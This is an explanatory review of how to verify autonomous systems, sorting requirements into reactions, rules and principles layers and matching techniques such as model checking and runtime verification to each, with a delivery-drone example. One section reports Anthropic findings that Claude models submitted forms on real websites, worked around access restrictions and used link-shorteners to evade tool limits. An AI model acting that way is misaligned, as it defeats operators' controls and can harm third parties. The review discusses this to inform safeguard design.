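# Choosing verification techniques for the reactions, rules and principles of an autonomous system

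## The three layers and the main verification techniques

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes its own decisions and acts on them without a human supervising each one. Self-driving cars and unmanned aircraft are the usual examples. A robot in an assembly plant may work alone all day, but it is automated rather than autonomous, because its owners control everything it can encounter and can therefore predict every decision it will make. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari et al., 2024) uses this contrast to limit its subject to systems that decide for themselves how to achieve the goals people give them.

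Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. This is hard for autonomous systems, partly because nobody can list, let alone test, every situation they will meet, and partly because different parts of the system must meet different kinds of requirement. Keeping an aircraft level in a gust is a problem of physics. Giving way to an aircraft on the right is a legal duty. Choosing where to come down when the engine fails over a town requires a judgement about which outcome is worst. A technique that gives strong evidence that the aircraft will stay level may give none about how well it chooses a landing site. General guidance has been slow to arrive. *Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Redfield, Mullins and colleagues, 2026) reported in June that a guide from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, was nearing completion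 after six years.

### Reactions, rules and principles

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) proposed sorting an autonomous system's decisions into three layers in *Towards a framework for certification of reliable autonomous systems*. They were studying certification, in which an independent body decides whether a product complies with regulations, and asked how anyone could certify an unmanned aircraft to fly itself in civilian airspace. A short companion piece, *Summarising a Framework for the Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2021), pairs each layer with a description of its surroundings and a standard for judging its behaviour.

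The reactions layer is the low-level control that senses the physical environment and responds to it. The standard example is an autopilot, which holds an aircraft on course by repeatedly measuring and correcting, without planning. Designers describe this layer's surroundings with a continuous model, typically equations of motion, and check whether physical quantities such as speeds, angles and distances stay within a mathematically defined region called the envelope of operation.

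The rules layer follows explicit rules in normal situations. In aviation, these are the rules of the air. ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, publishes them in *Annex 2* (2024), which requires two aircraft approaching head-on with a danger of collision to each turn right. At this layer, the surroundings are divided into discrete, anticipated scenarios, such as whether there is an aircraft ahead, and the system is checked against logical rules that it either obeys or breaks. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues knew of no industrial-strength system working at this layer, and their example was a hypothetical autopilot extended with a machine-readable copy of the rules of the air.

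The principles layer takes over when rules are missing, conflict or should be overridden. The aviation example is airmanship, the pilot's ability to cope with situations no manual foresaw, which only human pilots had in 2020. Nobody can supply a model of the surroundings for this layer, because it has to handle the unexpected. Its decisions can only be judged against a set of general principles with priorities among them. For instance, a pilot should try to save both lives and the aircraft, but should sacrifice the aircraft if saving both is impossible.

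Much of this layering predates the 2020 framework. Control engineers had long separated discrete, high-level decisions from the continuous control underneath. Other researchers had moved ethical or safety reasoning into a separate component, a "governor" that vets the options before the system acts. Fisher, Dennis and Webster had already based an approach to verification on the split between control and decision-making in *Verifying autonomous systems*. The framework adds a second division, within decision-making, between following the rules and deciding whether to break them.

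Rules and principles need separate layers because a system sometimes has good reason to break a rule. If a car meets an obstacle in its lane and the other lane is clear, a sensible driver crosses the line and goes round. The car would then fail a check against "never cross the line", but deleting the rule would remove the protection it gives at other times. Aviation law also allows exceptions. The pilot in command must follow the rules of the air but may depart from them where this is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", and the code does not list the circumstances. A human examiner trusts a trained pilot to recognise them, but for software someone must state the grounds for departure. Fisher and colleagues give the case of an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash near a geofence, a virtual boundary it must not cross. If the ground beyond the fence is empty and the ground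 on this side is full of people, the aircraft should warn air traffic control and cross, so evidence that it always respects geofences would count against it.

The three layers are called a "framework" rather than an "architecture" for two reasons. The first is to avoid confusion with the three-layer architecture in robotics, which is different. The second is to avoid implying that the software must be split into three matching pieces. The layers sort decisions and the requirements on them, so a single program may contain both rule-following and principled reasoning, and one manoeuvre may involve all three layers. Some systems barely need the principles layer. It is trivial for a robot vacuum cleaner, since switching off deals with nearly every mishap, whereas a delivery drone over a town clearly needs all three layers.

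### Meeting the specification and having the right one

People often confuse verification with validation. In *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, Fisher, Collins and colleagues describe verification as ensuring that a system matches its requirements, and validation as confirming that the finished system behaves as intended in the place where it will work. Validation therefore also checks whether the requirements fit what people need, and whether any model of the world that the verifiers relied on fits how the world behaves.

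A system can pass verification and still fail validation. Suppose the specification for an automated air traffic controller is that no two aircraft ever come into conflict. The controller could satisfy it by grounding every flight, which would make the airport useless. Fisher and colleagues, who use this example, would repair the specification by adding a minimum level of traffic or a maximum wait for permission to take off. A proof could not have revealed the omission, because it only checks the system against the specification as written. For the same reason, *A Design Theory for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) leaves the validation judgement to humans, while machines do much of the checking.

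In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues verified the decision-making program of a virtual unmanned aircraft by proving that it always keeps at least 500 feet from an intruding aircraft. They took this distance from a rule about low flying, assumed that it should hold throughout the flight, and had to supply a physical model of the airspace. Validation is still needed to establish whether 500 feet is the right distance and whether real aircraft move as the modelled ones do. The researchers proposed flight simulation as a way to assess the model.

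Before anyone can prove such a thing, the requirement needs a form that a computer can handle. The usual choice is temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary logic. Two operators do most of the work. "Always", written □, states that something holds at every point from now on. "Eventually", written ◇, states that it holds at some point, now or later. The head-on rule then becomes

□(headOn → ◇turnRight)

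or in words: at every moment, if another aircraft is approaching head-on with a danger of collision, then at that moment or later our aircraft turns right. The formula is precise, and its precision exposes two problems. "Eventually" carries no deadline, so an aircraft that turns right ten minutes too late still satisfies it; a usable version needs a time limit. And someone must decide which sensor readings count as headOn, since ICAO's phrase "danger of collision" leaves that to the pilot.

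Webster and colleagues wrote twenty-three properties of this general kind, fifteen of which came from interviews with experts about airmanship. A piece of airmanship seems to become a rule once somebody writes it down exactly, even though airmanship is supposed to belong to the principles layer, where nobody can say in advance what to do. The boundary between the two upper layers therefore shifts as specifications improve.

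### Six techniques

Static analysis examines program code without running it. The engineer gives the tool a program, or a fragment of one, together with a list of common coding errors or some assertions to check. The tool returns a list of possible defects. If the list is empty, the tool found none of the errors it looks for, but the program may still not do its job. The tool can detect that a function may read memory the program never allocated, but not that the function computes the wrong quantity. It may also miss errors or report ones that do not exist. Fisher and colleagues class the technique as non-exhaustive, which is slightly unfair to tools that use abstract interpretation. These tools replace the program's exact values with coarser ones that cover every possible run, so they can prove that certain errors, such as division by zero, never happen.

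Model checking needs a model of the system, written in a logical language, and a requirement, usually a temporal formula. The model checker explores every state that the model can reach. It then either confirms that the requirement always holds or produces a counterexample, a step-by-step run from the starting state to a violation. Engineers value counterexamples because they show where things went wrong. A positive result covers every run of the model, however unlikely, but the system may still misbehave if the model describes it wrongly. Models also quickly become too large for the available tools. Program model checking explores the program itself, so there is no separate model of it that could differ from the code. However, the check is slower and more complicated, and the program's surroundings still need a model.

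In theorem proving, a person builds a proof that the system meets its requirement, and a computer checks every step. The inputs are the theorem, the definitions that describe the system, and any axioms the proof needs. The output is a checked proof that the requirement follows from those definitions and axioms, even when it covers infinitely many cases. A failed attempt is harder to interpret than in model checking because it produces no counterexample. The theorem may be false, or the person may just not have found a proof. The main drawback is the skill the technique requires. When the system changes, the engineer can often replay the old proof and repair only the steps that no longer work.

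Simulation runs the system, or a model of it, in an artificial environment. The engineer supplies the system, the environment and a set of scenarios, and gets back a record of what happened. A good record means that the system behaved acceptably in those scenarios and that environment. Leahy and colleagues recommend simulation particularly where the system's actions could do harm in the real world. Crashing a virtual prototype also costs far less than crashing a physical one.

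Testing overlaps with simulation, and the two are often done together. A run counts as a test when somebody has chosen the cases and has a way to judge the results. Testing takes an executable system, or part of one, and test cases with expected results, and produces a verdict on each case. Tests may cover a single unit of code, several modules together, the complete system, or whether the customer will accept it. Passing any number of tests shows only that the system behaved well on those cases, so it cannot rule out bad behaviour in others.

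Runtime verification checks the current run of a system against a formal specification. A monitor receives time-stamped values from sensors and software, along with a requirement such as a temporal formula, and emits a stream of time-stamped verdicts. Positive verdicts show that the system has complied so far in this run, not that it will comply in future runs. Negative verdicts don't specify how to recover. For example, Leahy and colleagues describe a monitor that detects when a vehicle's brakes no longer slow it as they should, but something else must choose whether to brake earlier, drive only in safer conditions or stop altogether. Runtime enforcement goes further by blocking or replacing actions. Detection alone is not enough where a single violation would be intolerable, because the monitor detects the violation only as it happens.

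### Static or dynamic, exhaustive or sampled, formal or informal

Fisher and colleagues compare verification techniques on three scales. The first runs from static techniques, which analyse code or a model without running the real system, to dynamic ones, which check the system as it runs. The second runs from exhaustive techniques, which cover every possible behaviour, to sampled ones, which cover some. The third is how much of the problem is stated in mathematics or logic. Their review leaves out simulation, but simulation is easy to place on these scales.

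| Technique | Static or dynamic | Exhaustive or sampled | Formal or informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Static | Partial, though some tools cover every run for certain errors | Varies with the tool and the requirement |
| Model checking | Static | Exhaustive over the model | Formal model, formal requirement |
| Theorem proving | Static | Exhaustive over the system as defined | Formal definitions, formal requirement |
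| Simulation | Dynamic | Sampled | Informal, unless a formal requirement judges the runs |
| Testing | Dynamic | Sampled | Informal or semi-formal |
| Runtime verification | Dynamic | Sampled, one run at a time | Real system, formal requirement |

Fisher and colleagues call runtime verification semi-formal in one sentence and formal in another. Both descriptions are fair, because the requirement is as exact as in model checking, but it is checked against the real aircraft, for which nobody has a complete mathematical description. Exhaustive checking is mostly out of reach for systems of realistic industrial size unless engineers break the problem into parts and prove that the whole is correct if the parts are.

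The table also shows a trade-off between coverage and realism. Exhaustive techniques such as model checking cover every case, but only in a description of the system, so an engineer who uses nothing else depends on that description being accurate. Flight tests exercise the real machine but cover only a small part of what it might do, and an engineer who relies on them alone depends on having chosen the right flights.

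### What the system did and why

Most of these checks concern outward behaviour, such as whether the aircraft turned right. For some decisions an assessor also needs to know the reason, which requires a system whose reasons can be inspected. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is one such system. It is a program that stores statements about its surroundings (beliefs), statements it is to make true (desires, which programmers often call goals) and the courses of action it has selected (intentions). Webster and colleagues stress that these words are metaphors; a belief such as "altitude 1000" is an entry in a database.

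The agent acts according to plans, each with a trigger, a condition and some actions. In the unmanned aircraft, for example, one plan is roughly that when the agent acquires the goal of completing the mission, and its beliefs include "flight phase unknown" but not "connection okay", it sends a request to connect. Anyone who reads the program can see why the agent sent the request. A model checker can also use these beliefs and goals, so a specification can cover what the agent believes and intends as well as what it does.

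Fisher and colleagues show why this matters with an example of two cars driving at the same speed above the same limit. The first has a false belief about the limit. The second has the limit right but exceeds it because its program has concluded that a short burst of speed is the best or only way to avoid a crash. A speed recorder would show the same reading for both cars, and both violate the formula "always, speed is at or below the limit".

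The two faults, if there are two, lie in different places. The first car decided correctly based on a wrong belief, so its rule-following might pass every check, and the engineers should look at its map or its sign recognition. The second car knowingly broke a rule, so the assessor has to judge whether its priorities were acceptable, which may depend on the country. Fisher and colleagues note that German law, when they wrote, forbade speeding even in a life-threatening situation, because nobody may endanger one person to save another. The reason a car broke a rule therefore does not always excuse it, but the assessor can use that reason to decide which layer to examine.

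Regulation has only begun to catch up. In 2021 Fisher and colleagues found that existing standards took no account of a system's goals or intentions. IEEE standard 7001, published since then (IEEE, 2022), describes measurable, testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. An assessor can use it to judge how far a system exposes its reasons, but would need another criterion to decide whether avoiding that crash justified the speed.

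## Dividing functions and requirements among the layers

Engineers need a list of requirements before they can sort them into layers, and for an autonomous system much of that list usually does not exist. The makers of an ordinary aircraft specify what the aircraft must do but say little about the pilot, because they assume that a trained pilot will behave professionally. When software replaces the pilot, somebody has to specify what professional behaviour is. Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the licence that the human had to hold.

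### From a pilot's licence to a list of requirements

Where a job legally needs a licence, the licensing authority has already worked out much of what the job requires. The assessor of an autonomous system therefore looks at what the licence tests, what the authority assumes without testing, which laws apply, when breaking them is justified, and what the equipment's designers assumed about its human operator.

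Examiners test a pilot's physical skills, such as the fine adjustments needed to land a plane. The matching requirements for software belong to the reactions layer, and engineers can assess them in simulation or one sub-skill at a time. Examiners also test knowledge, such as what restrictions apply in each class of airspace and how to read the notices that warn pilots about new hazards. The requirements for this knowledge belong to the rules layer. A pilot must also understand which regulations outweigh others. Fisher and colleagues call this "ethical normalisation", and it supplies requirements for the principles layer.

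However, software should not be given the same written exam as a pilot. The exam works for people because their memory is limited, so a candidate who answers well has probably had to reason about the subject. A program could store every answer without applying any of them in flight. The assessor must either test the program in situations where it can behave correctly only by applying the knowledge, or prove that it always applies it.

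A pilot's licence also depends on abilities that nobody tests. Pilots can tell from an odd sound or vibration that something is wrong, even if they have never encountered it before. They know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts. Examiners assume that pilots will not crash on purpose, since pilots want to live. Software has none of these abilities unless someone requires them, and the requirements belong in different layers. Detecting the vibration belongs to the reactions, waiting for seat belts can be a rule, and the value of staying alive has to become a priority among the principles. Fisher and colleagues also want to write down prohibitions so obvious that regulations leave them out. For example, a radiation therapy machine must never irradiate a patient unless hospital staff have activated it.

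The applicable laws go directly into the rules layer. The assessor then has to establish when the system should override them, how it could recognise such a situation, and how it should decide what to do. The answers go into the principles layer. Fisher and colleagues imagine an unmanned aircraft that is about to crash and can hit either a pile of rubbish on the kerb or the car parked beside it. A cost function, which gives each outcome a number, could use the repair bill, in which case the aircraft would hit the rubbish. It could also rate any harm to a person as worse than any outcome in which nobody is hurt. The aircraft can only apply the cost function if its sensors can distinguish rubbish from a car, so this becomes a requirement on the sensors.

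The human interface is the easiest source of requirements to overlook. A cockpit is designed for human hands and reaction times, and for people who need a moment to understand a situation before they take control. It also relies on the pilot's common sense. A pilot will notice if a wing comes off, so the operator's requirements don't include checking that both wings are attached. Software would need an explicit requirement to recognise the loss and avoid any manoeuvre that depends on both wings. Fisher and colleagues cite Qantas flight 32 in 2010, in which an exploding engine set off a large number of seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. Engineers who replace a pilot can keep the existing interface, add a second one for the software or build a new one, but in each case they have to find out what the pilot was contributing.

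Some of the resulting requirements will be irrelevant. For example, an autopilot used only at cruising altitude does not need to land, although every pilot must learn how. Fisher and colleagues describe the procedure as an outline that needs refining through use, and note that unusual situations are particularly hard to anticipate.

### A delivery drone

One example is a drone that delivers parcels over a town. It flies at 15 metres per second and detects obstacles at 30 metres. It needs clearance to enter a geofenced area around a hospital's helicopter pad. If a motor or the battery fails, it may have to make a forced landing. The table shows what an assessor might get by applying the procedure to this drone.

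| Source of the requirement | What it yields for the drone | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Tested by the licence | Avoid obstacles and land within a marked area | Reactions |
| Tested by the licence | Know where clearance is necessary and how to request it | Rules |
| Assumed without a test | Notice unusual vibration in a motor | Reactions |
| Assumed without a test | Prefer losing the drone to injuring someone | Principles |
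| Law | Stay out of the geofenced area without clearance | Rules |
| Justified departure from the law | Cross the boundary if landing on the near side would endanger people | Principles |
| Human interface | Exchange clearance messages without a voice radio | Rules |
| Human interface | Recognise the loss of a propeller from its effects on flight | Reactions |

From this list, one requirement for each layer is enough to show how much they differ. For the reactions layer, the drone must never hit a stationary obstacle that its sensors can detect:

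□(distance > 0)

At 15 m/s, the drone reaches an obstacle 30 metres away in two seconds. To stop in that distance, it needs a deceleration of at least v²/2d = 15²/(2 × 30) = 3.75 m/s². If the software takes half a second to respond, the drone covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake, and the necessary deceleration rises to 5 m/s². Whether it can brake that hard with a heavy parcel and a tailwind depends on its motors, mass and aerodynamics.

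For the rules layer, the drone may enter the geofenced area only while it holds valid clearance:

□(enterGeofence → clearance)

The facts here are discrete, because the drone either has clearance at the moment of entry or does not. The formula covers only that moment, so another rule must specify whether the drone should leave or carry on if its clearance expires while it is inside.

The principles layer gets a requirement about priorities. In a forced landing, when the drone chooses among the places it can reach, it must put avoiding injury to people first, avoiding damage to property second, and saving itself and its parcel last. It may cross the geofence without clearance only if this reduces the danger to people, and it must warn air traffic control when it does.

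The last two requirements conflict as written, because an emergency crossing breaks the rule. The engineers could leave the rule strict and have someone review each violation afterwards. Or they could add an exception:

□(enterGeofence → (clearance ∨ emergencyCrossing))

The symbol ∨ means "or", and emergencyCrossing is true only when the principles layer has authorised the crossing. This keeps the rule simple enough to check exactly and leaves the hard judgement about when a crossing is justified to the principles layer. SLEEC rules, a notation for social, legal and ethical requirements, have built-in support for exceptions like this one.

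### Systems that need only two layers

The drone needs the principles layer largely because it has no harmless way to stop operating. If it switched off at 15 m/s, it would fall on whatever was below. A robot vacuum cleaner can switch off harmlessly, and Fisher and colleagues give it only a reactions layer for sensing and moving, and a rules layer for its schedule, speed limit and boundary. The rules also switch it off if it jams or overheats, and may postpone cleaning when there is a dinner party. The worst result they foresee is that someone trips over it, and they assume that people at home can see it and step around it.

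An autonomous trading system also has two layers, although it can do great harm. Its reactions are simple responses to the market, such as selling when a price crosses a threshold. Its rules cover broader patterns, such as expecting coal prices to rise when oil is scarce. A principles layer could suspend the usual strategy during a crash, but Fisher and colleagues doubt that anyone would use one, because trading moves too fast. This explains why the layer is missing but does not show that the system is safe without it. These systems became widely known after the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock exchange. Among the safety concerns, Fisher and colleagues list the need for a "kill switch", which would in effect leave exceptional decisions to a person.

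In a driverless train, the control and signalling computers handle reactions, while the rules layer plans the journey and the station stops. An international railway standard distinguishes driverless trains, which carry an attendant who can take over in an emergency, from unattended trains, which have no staff on board. The attendant can supply the judgement that the rules lack. Without an attendant, the train needs a principles layer, especially if it also chooses its own route. Fisher and colleagues report that a driverless underground system in Nuremberg had run for over a decade without an accident, with more than 99% punctuality. But an underground line has few surprises, so this record is little evidence of how driverless trams or regional trains would perform, since they encounter people, animals and fallen trees on the track.

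Engineers should be able to name what will handle exceptional cases before they leave out the principles layer. It is acceptable for the system to switch off or for an attendant to decide. If the engineers answer only that there will be no time, that is a warning that nothing will handle these cases.

### Requirements in the wrong layer

A requirement in the wrong layer can pass every check there and still let the system misbehave. Suppose the drone's control engineers notice that it wastes its remaining power turning away from the geofence when it is losing height quickly. They set the boundary control to switch off whenever the drone descends faster than 4 m/s. In doing so, they have decided that a falling drone may enter the area around the helicopter pad, and have recorded this ethical exception as a speed threshold in the flight controller.

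Checks on the reactions layer will probably not reveal that the exception is misplaced, because the drone stays within its operating envelope, but there are other signs. The engineers may be able to calculate that the drone cannot regain height once it is falling at 4 m/s, but that kind of calculation does not establish that it should then cross the boundary. The drone also behaves the same way whether the ground beyond is empty or crowded. A sharp downdraught can trigger the exception when nothing has failed, and the flight log will show a crossing without a reason. The flight controller should instead report that the drone cannot hold its height, and the principles layer should decide what follows.

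The reverse mistake is to write a vague principle as if it were a rule. An engineer might turn "land safely in an emergency" into

□(emergency → ◇landSafely)

which looks as exact as the clearance rule. The model checker needs a definition of landSafely, though, and the easiest one to supply is a touchdown speed below 2 m/s. The drone can then satisfy the formula by coming down gently on a busy road. A good sign of this mistake is that two competent assessors watch the same flight and disagree about whether the drone complied. Another is a definition that acquires a new exception after every trial.

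Fisher and colleagues propose a principle for a future self-driving car: it should slow down if the perceived risk of collision is high or its confidence in its perceptions is low. This has the "if…then" form of a rule, but deciding what counts as "high" or "low" requires judgement. If a programmer later sets "low" at 70%, the principle becomes a control threshold, and a decision about how much risk to impose on other road users is hidden in a settings file.

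Engineers can also place a requirement in too high a layer. If the drone weighs the benefit of a quick delivery against the duty to obtain clearance, it treats a firm legal rule as one consideration among several. Fisher and colleagues would have the assessor separate hard constraints from soft ones and ask whether some rules matter more than others. The drone's developers should settle both questions for the clearance rule before they write any code.

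### When the software has no layers

This division into layers may not apply to a system that learned to fly as a whole. A single neural network, a program that acquires its behaviour by training on examples, can turn camera images directly into motor commands. Such an "end-to-end" system has no separate autopilot, rule book or list of priorities for an assessor to inspect. Retraining it to fly more smoothly in wind might also change how it treats geofences, because nothing in its structure confines the change to one layer. Fisher and colleagues class the verification of learned systems as an open research challenge. For systems that keep learning in service, they expect some form of runtime verification will be needed, perhaps with limits on what the system may learn.

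Operators can write rules in plain English for agents built on language models, but writing a rule does not enforce it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites when they should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given.

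The cases involve two weaknesses. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions prohibited submitting anything "destructive" but did not rule out submitting forms. "Destructive" is a vague principle written as a rule, and clearer wording might have helped. Wording alone is a weaker remedy when a model works around a restriction it has already met. An instruction is one more input to the model and makes some actions less likely, whereas an access control blocks a request whatever the model produces. But an access control covers only the routes its designers thought of, as the link-shortening cases show. Anthropic's response included a much blunter control, turning off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

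The same cases cast doubt on one part of the licensing procedure, Fisher and colleagues' expectation that assessors of software could ignore personality traits that matter in pilots, such as impulsiveness. An assessor would want to test for a trained tendency to work around restrictions much as they would test a pilot for impulsiveness, even though the tendency is not a personality trait. For a drone controlled by a language model, "do not enter the geofenced area without clearance" states the requirement well, but putting it in the model's instructions provides no evidence that the drone will comply.

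The layers never had to match parts of the software, so they still apply when one network flies the drone, which partly answers the objection from learned systems. The 30-metre stopping requirement is still about physics, the clearance requirement is still a rule, and the choice of landing site still depends on priorities. An assessor can compare the flight log with the record of clearances without examining the inside of the network. For ethical matters, the licensing procedure already allows for software that does not reason explicitly about its priorities. If the software does, the assessor verifies them, and if it does not, the assessor uses scenarios designed to test for acceptable behaviour. Sorting the requirements therefore still helps show what evidence is missing, but it does not supply that evidence. When the drone chooses a bad landing site, the assessor may be unable to tell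 whether the network failed to detect the people there or gave them too little weight.

### Keeping the decisions explicit

Designers can avoid part of this problem by not letting a network make the important decisions. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) gives those decisions to a BDI agent and keeps machine learning for narrower jobs, such as classifying what a camera sees. A model checker can then examine the program that makes the decisions.

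Luckcuck and colleagues' architecture sends all the system's information through a "Central Executive", which consists of the agent and a component that builds explanations. Their worked example is a wheeled robot that inspects drums of radioactive waste. If the robot goes to waypoint C instead of waypoint B, an operator can ask why and learn that its sensors indicated an obstacle on the way to B. An inspector can also ask why the robot cannot go to a waypoint too close to a drum. The agent tries the instruction as a dry run and reports which condition prevents it. An assessor could use dry runs to check safety rules before connecting the software to a real robot, although the agent's reasoning cycle would probably need modification. Luckcuck and colleagues leave implementation to future work, so they have not yet shown how well the design performs.

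In the delivery drone, such an agent would apply the clearance rule and the landing priorities, while the autopilot controlled the flight and a neural network detected people on the ground. When the drone has two seconds to avoid an obstacle, data from the obstacle sensors should not have to go through the agent first. The architecture allows the sensors to send data straight to the autopilot, as long as the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time.

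This design makes the decision easy to inspect, but the beliefs behind it may still come from a learned component, such as a neural network. If the network classifies a crowded park as empty, the agent can follow its priorities perfectly and still land the drone among people. The network therefore needs its own requirement, such as a limit on how often it may classify an occupied landing site as empty.

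## Choosing a technique for each layer

Once engineers have assigned each requirement to a layer, they need a technique that can check it. Fisher and colleagues reviewed five of the six techniques in the table and judged where each one applies. The row for the sixth, simulation, draws on their licensing procedure, which recommends simulation for physical skills and staged scenarios for knowledge of rules and priorities. The procedure doesn't specify whether the scenarios should be real or simulated, and the two cells that begin with "Inferred" assume that they could be simulated. The other sixteen cells condense Fisher and colleagues' views.

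| Technique | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Poor fit: it would have to handle continuous physics | Main use: it finds common errors in the code | Poor fit: it would have to follow complex reasoning |
| Model checking | In use, but needs special numerical methods or a coarse model | Common: communication protocols suit it especially well | In use on BDI agents, including their ethical choices |
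| Theorem proving | In use, for example to prove that a controller is stable | Common: mature tools exist for proofs about software | Less common, though researchers have tried it |
| Simulation | Recommended for physical skills such as landing | Inferred: it can stage situations in which a rule applies | Inferred: it can stage a dilemma, but somebody must judge the choice |
| Testing | Common in industry | Common in industry | No proposals known in 2020 |
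| Runtime verification | In use, sometimes with an extra model of the system | Common: it compares each run with a formal rule | In use as an ethical monitor or "governor" |

The main reasons to simulate rule-following are the cost and danger of real trials. Fisher and colleagues note that trials on real railway track are extremely expensive and could not cover millions of different situations. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, adds that early trials with a real robot can endanger the testers. He cites a study in which even a crude simulation reproduced 32 of the 33 bugs found in a field test. For the delivery drone, a simulator could repeat the approach to the hospital's geofence thousands of times, varying when the clearance arrives.

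### Rare or impossible

A weak cell in the table can mean that people seldom use a technique there or that it cannot work there. Engineers need to know which, because more money or skill may be all that a rarely used technique needs, but would be wasted on one that cannot work.

Developers sometimes leave out a suitable technique only because of the effort or expense. Fisher and colleagues consider all five of their techniques suitable for the reactions and rules of a robot vacuum cleaner, but report that people often think them not worth the effort because the robot is harmless. Railway engineers reserve formal verification for the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking, because it is expensive and complex.

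Habit probably affects the choice of technique too. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) describes a survey in which 30% of respondents had used testing to verify and validate their models, 24% had used simulation, and 10% had used automated model analysis, a category that would include model checking. For the autonomous functions, automated model analysis fell to 3%. The samples are small, with 37 answers to the question about models and 34 to the one about autonomous functions. They also show only what developers do, so the 3% is not evidence that model checking would fail on the other systems.

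Money and skill would not help verify the reactions layer of an automated trading system. This layer is essentially a feedback controller, and control engineers have standard ways to prove such controllers stable. But the proof needs a precise model of the market, including other firms' trading systems, which those firms keep secret. Fisher and colleagues conclude that verification is of little value without such a model. Firms can still test their own systems, but testing cannot rule out a runaway feedback loop between different firms' systems.

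Static analysis mainly serves the rules layer, because requirements in the other two layers depend on things outside the code. For example, it cannot establish the drone's stopping requirement alone, because neither the drone's mass nor the wind appears in the program. The "poor fit" in the table refers only to the layer's requirements, and engineers should still use static analysis on the autopilot's code. A division by zero can crash an autopilot as easily as any other program, and EN 50128, a European railway standard, highly recommends static analysis for all safety-relevant software.

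Theorem proving for principles is rare but possible. *Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (2015) describes using an automated theorem prover to show that a desired outcome is guaranteed if a certain ethical code is in force. It expresses the code in deontic logic, which adds obligation and permission to ordinary logic. *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) formalises a version of Kant's moral philosophy in the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL and uses it to make ethical judgements. *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) proposes adapting this kind of technology so that future autonomous systems can reason explicitly about ethics. Fisher and colleagues are inconsistent about how rare such work is, because their review calls it "less common" but their discussion of self-driving cars mentions considerable work on vehicle control that extends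 to decisions in the principles layer.

These proofs show what a formalised ethical theory implies. To use them for the drone, someone would also have to prove that its software follows the theory and persuade others that the theory is the right one.

The empty cell for testing is the least convincing of the three. Fisher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no proposals for testing the principles layer, yet their own licensing procedure uses ethical scenarios to test software that does not state its priorities. They may have meant that nobody had developed a full testing method. *Automated Kantian Ethics* has since presented a limited testing framework, but it measures how faithfully a program reproduces the philosophical literature, so a drone could pass and still choose a terrible landing site.

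### What each technique needs

The cells are uneven mostly because a technique may need any of four things: a faithful model, a precise specification, a way to judge an outcome, or a running system.

Model checking and theorem proving need a faithful model and a precise specification. Static analysis works on the code instead of a model, but it still needs a specification, even if that is only the tool's standard list of errors. Runtime verification needs a precise specification and a running system. Testing needs a running system and a way to judge the outcome. Simulation also needs a way to judge the outcome, plus a faithful model of the surroundings and often of the system. The layers differ in how much of this is available.

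| Need | Reactions | Rules | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful model | Partly: equations of motion simplify the physics | Mostly: situations are discrete, but sensors must recognise them | No: the layer exists for situations nobody foresaw |
| Precise specification | Yes: limits on physical quantities | Mostly: somebody must translate the law into logic | Only where somebody has written the priorities down |
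| Way to judge an outcome | Yes: measurement | Yes, once the rule is precise | Often disputed |
| Running system | Yes, but trials can be dangerous | Yes | Yes, but the situations that matter are rare |

In the reactions layer, the weak point of a proof is the model it relies on. Suppose the engineers prove that the drone always stops in time, assuming that it responds within half a second and then brakes at 6 m/s². From 15 m/s, it travels 7.5 metres before braking and 18.75 metres while braking, so it stops 3.75 metres short of an obstacle first seen at 30 metres. If a tailwind and a heavy parcel reduce the braking to 4.5 m/s², the drone needs 32.5 metres and hits the obstacle. The proof is still correct, but its assumption about braking is false in these conditions.

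Model checking is also difficult here because the drone is a hybrid system, which mixes discrete decisions with continuous physical motion. Its distance from an obstacle can take infinitely many values, so a model checker cannot check them one by one. Engineers can use hybrid model checking, which solves the equations of motion numerically, or simplify the model. Rounding every distance to the nearest 5 metres makes the number of states finite, but it may hide an overshoot of 2.5 metres.

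The rules layer is weakest where sensor data and laws are translated into logic. Fisher and colleagues use the term "transduction" for turning sensor data into symbols that a program can reason about. The clearance rule uses the fact enterGeofence, but the drone only has an estimate of its position, which may be wrong by a few metres. A model checker can prove that the drone never enters without clearance according to that estimate, but the drone may still do so in reality, and a runtime monitor that relies on the same estimate will miss the violation. Fisher and colleagues would like regulators to publish their rules in a logical form so that manufacturers do not each have to translate them.

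Of the things that verification techniques need, the principles layer can readily supply only a running system, and even a running drone rarely meets the emergencies that matter. Fisher and colleagues regard it as an open question how to specify ethical reasoning and how to state the properties that a verifier should check. More recently, in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) tried to loosen the demand for precision by expressing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. A street could then count as "crowded" to degree 0.7. This suits the way people talk, but somebody still has to decide which streets to rate 0.7 and what the drone should do about them.

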